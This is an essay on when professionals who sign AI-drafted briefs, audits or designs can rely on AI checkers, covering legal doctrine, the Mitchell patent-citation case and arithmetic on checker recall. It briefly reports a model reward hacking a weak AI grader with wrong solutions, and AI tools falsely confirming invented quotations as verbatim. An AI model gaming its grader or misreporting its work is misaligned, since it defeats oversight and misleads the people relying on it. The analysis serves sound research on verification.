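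The sample also has to be recent, because a grader can become less accurate as the AI it grades changes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as its grader. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the grader accepted, so its marks rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the grader reliable for much longer, but in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to win by writing more. A company that trains its drafting tool against the same grader its customers use could unintentionally cause a similar problem.

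A signer who checks only a sample can certify its size, how she drew it and what she found. She can also state a belief about the error rate in the whole batch, much as an auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts. She can't vouch for any particular item outside the sample, so sampling is a poor fit for court filings, where a lawyer is responsible for each citation.

### Machine-checked proof

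A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Someone writes the claim in a formal language such as Lean, an AI writes the proof, and the program checks it. The person only has to confirm that the formal statement, including its definitions and any assumptions, matches the intended claim, and need not follow the proof.

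In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved a famous prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) describes such translation as "excruciatingly tedious" for people until very recently. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

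The proof shows that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The official problem has four accepted versions, and OpenAI proved the two that allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The Rundown AI notes that specialists can examine whether the formal statements and assumptions match the official problem. If the Lean statement had left out "smooth", the checker might have accepted a correct proof about an irregular force, which would not have answered the question. A specialist could find that mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, which takes far less time than reading the proof.

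No licensing board requires a signature on a theorem, but if one did, the signer would have better evidence for certifying that the output was right than any of the other designs provides.

This is rarely possible for briefs, audits and diagnoses, because nobody can write their claims in a form that a checker accepts. "Existing law supports this argument" and "fairly, in all material respects" have no agreed formal definition, and experts disagree about how to apply them. These claims also depend on facts outside the document. A proof could establish that a company's total sales match its invoices, but not that customers received the goods, and a diagnosis depends on what the patient remembered to mention.

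Some professional work does have an exact specification. A checker could verify that the arithmetic in a set of accounts is correct, or that a beam satisfies the building code's formula for a given load, but the signer would still have to check that the load was right.

### What the signer could certify

| Design | The output is right | A stated check took place | The signer directed the work |
|---|---|---|---|
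| AI critique | Supported, if the critic's recall is known | Yes | No |
| Debate | Supported mainly for the disputed point | Yes | No |
| Checkable parts | Supported, if the parts cover the whole task | Yes | Yes, if she chose the parts and decided the main ones in time |
| AI graders with human samples | Supported for the batch, within a margin of error | Yes | No |
| Machine-checked proof | Strongly supported for the formal statement | Yes | No, unless she also planned the work |

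The middle column means little unless the certificate also states how often the check fails, because a signer can truthfully describe even a weak check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) identifies two rates that matter when a person tests an AI's answer: how often the check passes a false claim, and how often the person does the check incorrectly. Suppose a check done correctly passes 20% of false claims, and the signer does it incorrectly one time in ten. If an incorrect check catches nothing, 28% of false claims will get through. Requiring claims to pass three such checks would reduce that to about 2%, but only if the checks fail independently.

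A signer who owes only responsibility can use any of the five designs, so she can choose whichever leaves the fewest costly errors.

A duty of personal performance is stricter. A lawyer who must carefully check every citation, as the court in *Noland* required, fails that duty if she only judges a debate about one of them, or if she relies on an AI grader and reads a sample. Using AI critique meets the duty only if she also reads the whole brief. The critique may then catch more errors, but it saves her little time. Breaking the work into parts can satisfy the duty if she decides each part that the rule reserves for her.

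An engineer might have a machine-checked proof that her bridge satisfies every formula in the building code and still be unable to seal the drawings, because she did not direct the design. Another engineer who directed the work but made an arithmetic mistake would have the right to seal hers, even though a client who cared only about those formulas would be better off with the first bridge.

Defenders of personal performance can reasonably reply that a signer who works through a problem may notice that the AI has solved the wrong one. Nobody answering questions about gardening advice could do that. The signer can also explain her decisions later, as North Carolina expects of its engineers. But both benefits come from understanding the work, and a rule that only requires her to read it does not guarantee that she will understand it.

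### How a duty to sign could help

Every design except machine-checked proof relies on a person who takes the final decision seriously. The raters in the experiments were mostly paid online workers. A signer has more to lose and so a stronger reason to open the cited case when an AI critic objects to it. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only when the judge verified what they said, so a signer's motivation could matter a great deal. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments used judges who would have to answer for a mistake.

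A human signer also tends to make different mistakes from an AI. Shi and colleagues measured how much errors overlapped on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both always fail on the same questions. The overlap was 0.60 between two AI models and 0.41 between a person and a model. A company that replaced its human signer with another AI checker could therefore lose some of the variety that makes a second check useful, even if the new checker were more accurate.

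The duty can also leave a useful record. If a firm keeps the draft, the AI's comments and the signer's response to each one, then when an error comes to light it can check whether the AI missed it or the signer dismissed a warning about it. The two failures call for different remedies. Over time, the firm could estimate what share of the errors in its own work the AI and the signer each catch. OpenAI's 52.7% figure measures how often programmers acted on comments, so it can't be used to estimate how many faults the reviewer missed.

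The record only helps if people report errors. A signer who expects punishment has a reason to correct a mistake quietly.

### How it could get in the way

The plainest objection to requiring a human signer is that human review is slow. The human reviewers in the 2024 OpenAI study spent about fifty minutes on each short piece of code. At that rate, reviewing 100,000 code changes a day would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that AI agents already exceed the "span of control" of the people legally responsible for them. It cites Zhu and colleagues, who found the problem worst for tasks that are easy to do and hard to verify. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how to extend human oversight to such large volumes.

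Debate and sampling are meant to solve this problem by reducing how much a person has to read. A rule that still requires the signer to read everything removes most of that benefit and makes it likely that she will review the work in name only. Making her responsible without requiring her to read everything avoids this, but some work will then go out that no human has seen.

A signing duty may also favour work that looks easy to check. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people judging AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. If a company trains its AI on which drafts its signers approve, the AI could learn to produce those features instead of better work, much as Kenton and colleagues' model learned to satisfy its grader. Signers might also reject good but unusual work. For example, an engineer may prefer an ordinary truss to a lighter shape she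 would struggle to defend before a licensing board.

Some of that preference is healthy, because work that really is easier to check is safer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their debate to reject arguments that are too delicate to trust. The preference becomes a problem when a draft only looks easy to check.

A signer may overrule an AI checker that is better than she is, and this objection will probably grow the most. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided panels corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of the questions but were wrong on another 15.5% that it had right. Always using the panels' answers would have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after debates, while AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5%.

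Liability could make a signer avoid a good checker. If the checker raises fifty warnings about a brief and she dismisses one that turns out to be right, the log is evidence that she knew of the problem. A lawyer who never ran the checker can say that she noticed nothing. None of these studies measured whether signers avoid checkers for this reason, but they have an incentive to unless failing to use a good checker also counts against them.

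## When a signer may rely on an AI checker

A lawyer can run an AI checker before signing and still face discipline. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) describes a patent attorney who used one AI tool to draft part of a court filing and another to review it. False citations reached the court anyway, and in 2026 the US Patent and Trademark Office publicly reprimanded him.

### Mitchell's two AI tools

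Brian Mitchell represented Magpul, a maker of firearm accessories, in a lawsuit over patents on ammunition magazines. In such cases the judge decides what disputed words in the patent mean, and each side supports its reading with passages from the patent and from the applicant's correspondence with the Patent Office. Mitchell's citations in Magpul Industries and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Claim Construction Chart* (2025) included column and line numbers and apparently exact quotations. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that only two of his 22 citations to the patents' descriptions were real, and none of his 26 citations to the correspondence were.

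Mitchell told the judge that he had uploaded the record and asked the AI for supporting passages. He asked it to confirm that the quotations were verbatim and then to double-check its work, and it did both. He then submitted the results to a different AI, which he said "compounded the problem". In his milder written account ten days earlier, in Magpul Industries and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025), he said the second tool had failed to identify the extent of the problem, which suggests it may have caught something. He also admitted that he had not checked the citations against the sources thoroughly enough, and that he had taken on more work than he could manage alone.

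The other side's lawyers found problems with two of the ten disputed terms. Mitchell then reviewed his whole part of the chart and sent them a corrected version the next day, so the check he had skipped would have taken about a day.

The trial court imposed no sanction. The Patent Office could still discipline Mitchell, who had never appeared before it, because he was registered with it. The Office approved a settlement in an order dated July 27, 2026. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the Office posted the order a month later. According to the patent law blog IP Update, the Office attributed the violations to Mitchell's failure to appreciate AI's limitations and to verify its output.

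By that account, the Office faulted Mitchell for the lack of a human check and did not treat the use of a second AI as misconduct. But it concluded that he had failed to verify the chart even though he had asked two AI systems to verify it, so on these facts, at least, an AI's approval did not count as verification.

Mitchell settled, so nobody argued the opposite case, and the order doesn't decide whether he could have relied on a checker he had tested or one whose results he had sampled. But under USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024), a person who simply assumes that an AI tool is accurate has not made a reasonable inquiry. Foley & Lardner's *U.S. Patent Office Issues Guidance on Use of AI in Legal Proceedings* quotes the Office's then director as saying that whoever presents a signed paper must review it. This general advice covers papers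 filed with the Office, so it did not govern Mitchell's chart.

### What signers may take from other people

Signers relied on other people's checking long before AI, and existing law governs when they may. Lawyers have the least latitude to do this. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), one lawyer researched a health company and drafted a complaint after a newspaper reported share sales by the company's insiders. Two other lawyers filed near-copies for their own clients, relying on the article and his research.

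The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld the finding that the two lawyers had violated Rule 11. No deadline had prevented them from reading the same public material themselves. A signer who makes no inquiry of her own breaks the rule even if the paper turns out to be sound, so the quality of the first lawyer's research didn't matter. Rule 11's factors allow some reliance on another lawyer, but after *Garr* that seems to help mainly with things the signer can't readily check.

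The Third Circuit has since criticised a lawyer who filed false authorities that his client had obtained from AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. Scolds Atty For Using Client's AI Hallucinations* quotes Judge Cindy Chung as saying that the court had first credited him with honest mistakes because he had signed the brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. He may have avoided a fine because he depended on colleagues, but the judge still found him in breach.

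Auditors may rely on others more, but under more conditions. Under the auditing standard AS 1210, a partner who cannot value an oil field can hire a petroleum engineer. She must assess his knowledge and skill, and whether any relationship with the company could bias him. The two must agree on what he will do and who will test the company's data. She does not have to repeat his geological work, but she must then evaluate his report and do further work if it conflicts with other evidence or contains serious limitations.

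AS 1210 defines a specialist as a person or firm with skill in a field other than accounting or auditing. Software that checks journal entries doesn't meet this definition, because it isn't a person or firm and its skill is in accounting or auditing. A partner can therefore apply the standard's conditions to an AI checker but can't claim the standard's protection.

The most generous rule comes from section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. A company that sells shares or bonds to the public must file a registration statement, which its directors and senior officers sign. If the statement is materially false, investors can sue the signers and the underwriters, the banks that sell the securities. A signer can defend herself on most of the document by showing that she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it. She doesn't have to investigate the parts that rest on an expert's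 authority, such as audited accounts, and only needs to have had no reasonable ground to disbelieve them.

In exchange, the expert must consent in writing to being named and is liable to investors for his part.

*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) concerned a builder of bowling alleys that went bankrupt after selling bonds. The judge allowed outside directors to rely on the auditors for the audited figures, but not on the professionals who had helped prepare the rest of the registration statement. The underwriters' lawyer had questioned the managers and accepted their answers without reading contracts and other records that would have shown the answers were wrong. Mitchell made much the same mistake when he asked the AI whether its quotations were verbatim.

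A signer can also lose the right to rely on an expert. The telephone company WorldCom had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as assets, and the banks that sold its bonds argued that they had been entitled to rely on its audited accounts. In 2004 Judge Denise Cote refused to rule for the banks without a trial. WorldCom had reported spending a noticeably smaller share of its revenue on using other companies' lines than its main rivals did, and a jury could find that this should have prompted the banks to investigate. Cote also held that the banks could not treat the auditors' letters to them about later, unaudited figures as an expert's opinion. The banks settled, so no jury decided whether they should have investigated.

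Five conditions recur across these rules, though no rule contains them all. The signer knows that the other person is competent. That person is independent, has a defined task, and has produced nothing that should make the signer suspicious. The signer also does some testing of her own, except under section 11.

### Holding an AI checker to the same conditions

**Competence.** A petroleum engineer has qualifications and a record of past work. The nearest equivalent for an AI checker is its measured recall on the kind of error the signer wants it to find. A good score on one kind of error is weak evidence of a good score on another. Given the results Liu and colleagues reported, a lawyer could reasonably call GPT-5 competent to check quotations but not page numbers.

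Official approval of an AI tool may not help a signer decide whether to rely on it. Williams notes that when New York's court system approves a tool for its judges and staff, it certifies that the tool is technologically safe but does not decide whether it suits any particular task.

An AI checker can also lose its competence after an update. A human specialist's knowledge changes little over a few months, but a software company can replace the model behind a product overnight. Williams cites research showing that performance can shift even within a named version. Newer models aren't always better. Liu and colleagues found more false citations from GPT-5.1 than from an older model. A firm should record the version it tested and repeat a short test after each change. If the vendor doesn't announce changes, the firm may have to repeat the test on a schedule.

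**Independence.** AS 1210 is mainly about a specialist's ties to the company. An AI checker can have no such ties and still err on the same items as the AI that wrote the draft. Shi and colleagues found more overlap between two AI models' errors than between a person's and a model's. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may accept the same popular misreading of a case. The drafting tool is the least independent checker of its own work.

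Switching to another company's model helps somewhat, but a different kind of check, such as an ordinary text search, probably helps more. How plausible a quotation sounds doesn't affect whether a search finds it in the source. A search would have exposed the invented quotations from Magpul's patents. Patent correspondence is often available only as scanned pages, so a search might miss some genuine passages there, but that would be harmless because the lawyer would then open the page and see the words.

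**Defined scope.** The chart contained 46 false citations. A checker with an even chance of catching each one should have flagged about 23, and bad luck can't explain why Mitchell's second tool helped so little. Mitchell said at the hearing that he submitted "the results" to it. If he did not also give it the patents and the correspondence, it could check only whether the quotations sounded right.

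A signer should make sure the checker has the sources and ask it for a separate result on each item, with the matching passage attached. If the checker couldn't open a source, she should treat that citation as unchecked. A general statement that the document looks accurate is of little use, like the letters on WorldCom's unaudited figures.

A result that is too good can be a warning sign. If a firm's AI drafts usually contain two or three bad citations and the checker flags none in a forty-citation brief, the signer should find out whether the check worked. She should also be suspicious if two checkers disagree, if she finds an error that the checker missed, or if the work differs from what she tested. The Texas lawyer in *Withers* had this last warning because she knew the software wasn't built for Mississippi law.

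Testing an AI checker means reviewing some of the items it passed as well as those it flagged. A signer who reviews only the flagged items can find false alarms but not missed errors. Even careful testing may undercount failures because, as Williams points out, outsiders can see only the failures that appear in a commercial tool's outputs.

Unlike every human in the older rules, an AI checker that met all five conditions still could not be penalised for a mistake. The lawyer who drafted the complaint in *Garr* could lose his licence, and an auditor is liable under section 11. An AI checker's vendor could accept liability, as the maker of the eye-screening software did. A signer without such an agreement has only the evidence about the tool to justify relying on it, so that evidence should be better than she would demand from a colleague.

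### Opinion 512 and the missing evidence

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the best authority for checking less. It says the amount of verification a lawyer owes "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". In one example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate, she may not need to read every remaining contract.

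This latitude is narrower for court filings. Under the opinion, a lawyer must review AI output, including the citations, before giving it to a court, and must correct errors such as a missing controlling authority. A lawyer also may not leave professional judgment to a tool. The opinion is advice on model rules, and states adopt their own versions of those rules, so a judge or a state regulator can demand more.

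Williams, who works in New York's appellate courts, asks what a lawyer would need to know to follow such advice. He analysed the rules, policies and guidelines on AI that apply in New York's courts, and matched the duties in them to concepts from research on how people use automated systems:

| Legal duty | Research concept | What the signer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capabilities and limits | Calibration | Her confidence matches what the tool can do |
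| Verify in proportion to the tool and task | Functional specificity | She trusts particular functions, not the tool as a whole |
| Review before signing | Reliance decision | She accepts correct output and rejects incorrect output |

"Appropriate reliance" means accepting an AI tool's correct output and rejecting its incorrect output. Researchers can measure how often people do each for a given tool and task. A lawyer who rejected everything would catch every error but gain nothing from the tool, while one who accepted everything would miss every error.

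To decide how carefully to check an AI tool's work, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to notice them. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure only how often the tools fail.

A signer cannot find errors of omission by reviewing a draft, and these errors are common enough to worry judges. Williams cites a New York judge who said that ignoring controlling appellate decisions is a major problem in AI-generated filings.

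Williams mainly complains that legal institutions use procedure in place of evidence. New York's documents repeatedly call for error rates, independent tests and lists of tools to avoid. Hardly any of this exists, so organisations prescribe what they can: written policies, training, pilot projects and human review. A firm might try a tool on a few documents, be satisfied with the results and rely on it from then on, without producing evidence that another firm could use. Opinion 512 lets lawyers draw on other people's expertise, but Williams objects that the experts have no settled body of evidence to consult. Legal aid organisations, which have little money, are told to establish their own error rates.

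The complaint is largely fair, and *Mitchell* supports it. Checking twice with AI looks diligent, but he had no evidence that either check worked.

Williams goes too far, though, when he says that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents because each one is unique. Even a unique brief contains quotations that either match their sources or don't, and Liu and colleagues counted how many altered quotations a checker found. His point is stronger for the quality of an argument or the completeness of the research.

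He acknowledges that lawyers do have good evidence about software in one area. Parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and there may be millions. Software can sort them, while lawyers label a sample by hand to measure its recall, the share of relevant documents it finds. American courts have accepted this method for more than a decade, so a lawyer can already sign for a set of documents that nobody has read in full.

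Williams gives three reasons it works there: the software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. Matching quotations in a brief nearly meets the first two conditions but not the third, because a court won't excuse an invented quotation on the ground that the other 97% were real.

### A test of reasonable inquiry

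No court or regulator has adopted a complete test for AI-drafted work. One of the options Williams lists for a lawyer who finds verification burdensome offers a starting point. She can divide the work and use the tool only on tasks where she knows how reliable it is and can check the result.

Whether a signer may rely on a checker could depend on what it takes to find each kind of error. If finding the error requires understanding a source, the signer reads the source herself. If it requires only an exact comparison, she may use a tested checker. If nothing in the draft would reveal the error, she has to redo that part of the work without starting from the draft.

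| Part of the work | What the signer does | Current law or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cited cases, statutes and evidence | Opens each source and confirms that it supports the point | Current law in courts that require a personal check, such as the one that decided *Noland*. A proposal as a uniform rule |
| Quotations, page numbers, dates and sums | May leave the comparison to a checker tested on that kind of error. She opens every item it flags and a random sample of those it passes | Proposal, in the spirit of Opinion 512. Not enough where a judge requires human verification |
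| Contrary authority and missing facts | Searches again, starting from the legal question and the client's file | Lawyers must already disclose controlling adverse authority. Searching separately from the draft is a proposal |
| Whether the argument holds | Decides herself | Current law under *Pavelic* and Opinion 512 |
| Record of the check | Keeps the details listed below | Mostly a proposal for lawyers. Auditors must already document their work |

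The signer has to check personally that each source supports what the draft says about it, as well as that the source exists. The law firm Finnegan warns patent lawyers that the errors that are harder to catch involve real material, such as an earlier patent that the AI summarises in a way that changes what it teaches. An AI checker that confirms only the patent number will miss that kind of error.

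An AI checker should be tested on documents like the signer's, with planted errors of the kind it is meant to catch. If it found all 60 altered quotations in such a test, it probably misses fewer than one in 20. It should also be given the sources, and it should not be the model that wrote the draft. If any of these conditions is not met, the signer should compare the draft with the sources herself.

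The record can be short, and software could produce much of it:

- the name and version of each AI tool, and the date
- the sources the checker had, and its result for each item
- which sources the signer opened
- her searches for contrary authority, including those that found nothing
- what she did about each warning, with a reason if she dismissed it

Vice Chancellor Will asked the lawyers in the Delaware case for several of these details after they filed a faulty brief. A record of dismissed warnings could be used against a signer, but a sensible reason for dismissing a warning, written down at the time, is good evidence that she acted reasonably. Without a record, she would have to persuade a judge from memory.

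How much checking a signer may leave to AI would differ in other professions. An audit partner could leave far more to a tested checker, because her opinion can stand despite small errors. For an engineer, the test covers only the check before sealing, and she has a separate duty to direct the design.

### The test on a brief

Suppose an AI tool drafts a brief for a warehouse worker who says she was fired for reporting a blocked fire exit. Her employer has asked the judge to reject the claim without a trial. The draft cites 24 cases, quotes 30 passages from them and refers 35 times to testimony and emails.

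Before reading the draft, the worker's lawyer spends an hour researching the legal question. She finds a recent decision by the controlling appeals court that limits protection to workers who complained to a manager. The draft doesn't mention the decision, so she adds it and explains why a shift supervisor counts as a manager.

She then opens all 24 cases and reads the relevant parts, which takes six hours at 15 minutes each. They all exist, but one applies a different statute that is more favourable to workers, so she removes it.

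Next she runs a checker that the firm has tested on its old briefs, and gives it the opinions and the case file. It flags three of the 30 quotations. Two are missing words, and the third is a false alarm caused by a bad scan. She compares five of the other 27 by hand and finds no mistakes. Five is too few to prove much about the checker, but comparing them might reveal that it had lost access to the sources.

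The lawyer also opens the 35 pieces of evidence. The draft quotes an email in which the supervisor complains about the worker's safety report. The quotation is accurate, so the checker passed it, but in the next line the supervisor says he had already decided to dismiss the worker for lateness. The lawyer has to deal with that line before the employer's lawyers point it out.

Finally, she asks the AI to shorten the brief. She reads every edit, opens the source for any sentence whose meaning has changed, and reruns the quotation check.

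The checker found two errors and saved her perhaps an hour of comparing text. She found the three more damaging problems herself: the missing decision, the case under the wrong statute and the rest of the email. If she had relied on the checker alone, all three would have gone to the court.

She still spent most of her time reading. Williams mentions a "verification-value paradox", in which verifying AI output takes up much of the time the AI saved. This lawyer may still have saved time overall, since she would also have had to read the cases to draft the brief herself. The test would save her much more time on a job like the contract summaries in Opinion 512, where a tested tool can do most of the work.

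In a court like Judge Robertson's, which requires a human to verify each authority, the signer's reading of the cases should meet that requirement, though she would be wise to check all 30 quotations against the cases herself. If the brief were due that night, she could delete the authorities she had no time to open, because it would be safer to sign a brief with ten cases she had read than one with 24 unread cases.

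## Deciding how much the signer must check: a worked example

A signer who cannot open every source before a deadline has to choose which claims to check. The signer can use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how many errors each choice would leave.

In this invented case, an AI drafts a long brief with 200 checkable claims, such as quotations, page numbers, dates and descriptions of what a court decided. Six of them (3%) are wrong. The lawyer who must sign the brief has time to check 100 claims, and she notices 60% of the errors in the claims she checks. The 3% error rate is within the range of false-citation rates that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT models, and the 60% catch rate is within the range for humans in experiments. A court that expects her to read every authority herself would not allow her to check only half the claims.

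If she picks 100 claims at random, on average she comes across three of the six errors and catches 1.8, so 4.2 go to the court.

Now she adds an AI checker with 90% recall that also wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims.

1. The checker flags 5.4 of the six errors (6 × 0.90) and 9.7 of the 194 correct claims (194 × 0.05), which makes about 15 flags.
2. She checks all 15. A flag tells her where to look, so she confirms 95% of the real errors and fixes 5.13.
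3. She has about 85 checks left for the 185 unflagged claims, enough to cover 46% of them. Those claims contain the 0.6 errors that the checker missed. She meets 0.28 of these and catches 0.17.
4. That leaves 6 − 5.13 − 0.17, or about 0.7 errors.

The 0.7 is an average over many such briefs. If each error has the same chance of being missed, independently of the others, just over half of the briefs would still reach the court with at least one error.

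Almost all of the improvement comes from the flags. She fixes one error for every three flagged claims she checks, versus one for every 56 she checks at random without AI. Among the claims the checker passed, she would have to check more than 500 to find one error, which would take about 43 hours at five minutes each.

### When the signer and the checker miss the same errors

The result depends heavily on the 90% recall. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations and asked fourteen AI set-ups whether the cited source supported the text. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations to a wrong case, but in legal briefs they caught only 52% to 83% of the citations to the right case but the wrong page. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 97% of the wrong cases and 54% of the wrong pages, and it wrongly flagged about 5% of the valid citations. Such a checker could therefore have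 90% recall on one brief and 50% on another, depending on which errors the drafting tool makes. Newer models may do better.

A checker that flags more citations does not always help. GPT-4o caught 80% of the wrong pages in briefs but also flagged half the valid citations. On the invented brief, it would raise about 100 false alarms, enough to use up all the lawyer's time.

Recall can also depend on what the checker is told about the draft. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each with nine figures from company accounts. Three briefs in ten contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. It corrected the error every time it opened a line that exposed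 one, so it missed errors only because it looked up fewer figures. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. A firm should probably not tell its checker how good the drafting tool is.

Suppose the checker tends to miss the kinds of errors the drafting tool makes, and its recall falls to 50%. It flags three of the six errors, and the lawyer fixes 2.85 of them on average. The other three are among the 187 unflagged claims, and she can check 87 of those. On average, her checks cover 1.4 of these errors and she catches 0.84, so about 2.3 of the six remain.

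She may also be worse than usual at finding the errors the checker missed, because they are probably the subtle ones and the lack of a flag may make her read less carefully. If she catches only 20% of those she comes across, she finds 0.28 errors instead of 0.84, and about 2.9 remain.

Her checks of unflagged claims should reveal a bad checker. Over five such briefs, she would expect to find about one missed error if the AI's recall is 90% and about four if it is 50%. But if she catches only 20% of the errors the bad checker misses, she would find one or two, about as many as with the good checker. Her checks are least likely to reveal the problem when she and the AI miss the same kinds of errors. To notice it, the firm would need to plant errors or use a second reviewer who works differently.

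A second AI checker helps, but less than it would if the two checkers' mistakes were independent. Two independent checkers with 90% recall would both miss 1% of errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the mistakes of ten AI judges, which together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. With that correlation, the two checkers would both miss almost 3% of errors, compared with 10% for one checker. The benefit may be smaller when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between the mistakes of such models.

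### Three rules on the same numbers

The lawyer could check everything, check only the flagged items, or check the flagged items and then a random sample of the rest. The last three columns give the average number of errors left under each set of assumptions.

| Rule | Checks | AI recall 90% | AI recall 50% | AI recall 50%, and she catches 20% of what it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything, without AI | 200 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
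| Check everything, with AI flags | 200 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Check flags only | 13 to 15 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Check flags plus a random sample | 100 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Checking everything takes twice the time she has. If she rushed through all 200 claims, her 60% detection rate would presumably fall. When the AI checker is good, reading everything carefully without it leaves more errors than checking the flagged claims plus a sample. When the checker's recall is 50%, the two methods leave nearly the same number. In the last column, adding AI to a full reading slightly increases the errors left because of the model's assumption that she misses more errors in unflagged claims.

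Recall only has to exceed about 32% for checking the flags alone to fix more errors than reading 100 random claims. Checking the flags fixes 6 × recall × 0.95 errors, or 5.7 × recall, while random reading fixes 1.8, so the two are equal when recall is 1.8 ÷ 5.7. At that recall, the signer makes about 12 checks instead of 100.

If the rule requires her to check only what is flagged, she still won't know what the checker missed, and some AI companies review only a small share of their flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's reporting that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that staff review about 50 of them.

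*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared similar rules for SNAP, the American food benefit programme, by simulating reviews on real records of past errors. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of the benefits. Checking only the AI flags brought 19 of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6% below that threshold. Checking the flags and then searching unflagged cases, riskiest first, brought 26 below it. Searching by risk without AI brought 25 below it, but typically cost about seven times as much.

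Nobody has measured how well an AI would do this job, so the simulation had to assume it. When Chohlas-Wood changed which kinds of errors the AI could detect, the flags-only result ranged from 14 to 27 jurisdictions, while the combined rule's result stayed between 25 and 27. The additional search therefore mainly protects against a wrong assumption about what the AI can detect.

Checking the riskiest items first finds more errors than checking a random sample, if the risk ranking is good. One way to rank the items is by the drafting tool's stated confidence. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI on financial documents and found that people had to review all of the output when the tool stated no confidence. When it cited sources and stated its confidence, they could review 49% and usually keep the remaining errors within 1%. But on summaries of real company filings, the stated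 confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong. A ranked search also gives the lawyer little information about the lowest-ranked items, so she should keep some of her checks random.

### What an error-free sample proves

Suppose the lawyer checks *n* random claims and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all claims were wrong, the chance of that happening would be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, she needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

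n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and she rounds the result up. For a rate of 5% she needs 59 clean checks, and for 1% she needs 299. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ *p*. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors, gives 5% or less as an example of a tolerable failure rate for a company control that the auditor relies on heavily.

The formula assumes that she notices every error she meets. If she notices only 60%, she needs 99 clean checks to support the 5% claim and 498 to support the 1% claim. The count also rises if she finds an error. If she notices every error and the sample contains one, she needs about 470 checks to support the 1% claim.

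This method is poorly suited to a single brief. The brief has only 200 claims, so she can't check 299. If she checked 59 and found them all correct, the other 141 could still contain eight errors.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the exact formula for one document. If it has *n* claims, *f* of them false, and someone checks *b* at random without making mistakes, the chance of missing every false claim is:

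C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. If one claim in 200 is false, the chance of missing it is 1 − b/200, so she would have to check 190 claims to have a 95% chance of finding it. An invented case can bring a penalty even if it is the only error in the brief, so finding no errors in a small sample should not reassure her much.

Longer documents need more checks too. Suppose a document is equally likely to be clean or to contain two errors. Bańka and Chudziak calculate that a signer who finds no errors must have checked 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be 80% confident that the document is clean. If the number of checks is fixed, padding a draft with true statements makes its errors less likely to be found.

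Sampling works better for a stream of filings. Suppose a firm files 50 such briefs a year, containing 10,000 claims in total, and checks 299 of those claims, or about six per brief. If all 299 are correct, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 100 of the year's claims are wrong, an average of fewer than two per brief. That helps it decide whether to keep the drafting tool and how much checking to plan for next year, but it doesn't show that any particular brief is free of errors. The firm should also spread the sample across the year, because errors may cluster in one careless lawyer's work or after one bad update, and a sample of 299 claims from two briefs would probably miss them.

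Lijo uses the same formula to work out when people could stop checking. In one example, an error takes ten hours to fix after release, ten minutes to fix before release, and five minutes on average to find. Checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To establish that the rate is that low, people would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

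### Errors that matter more

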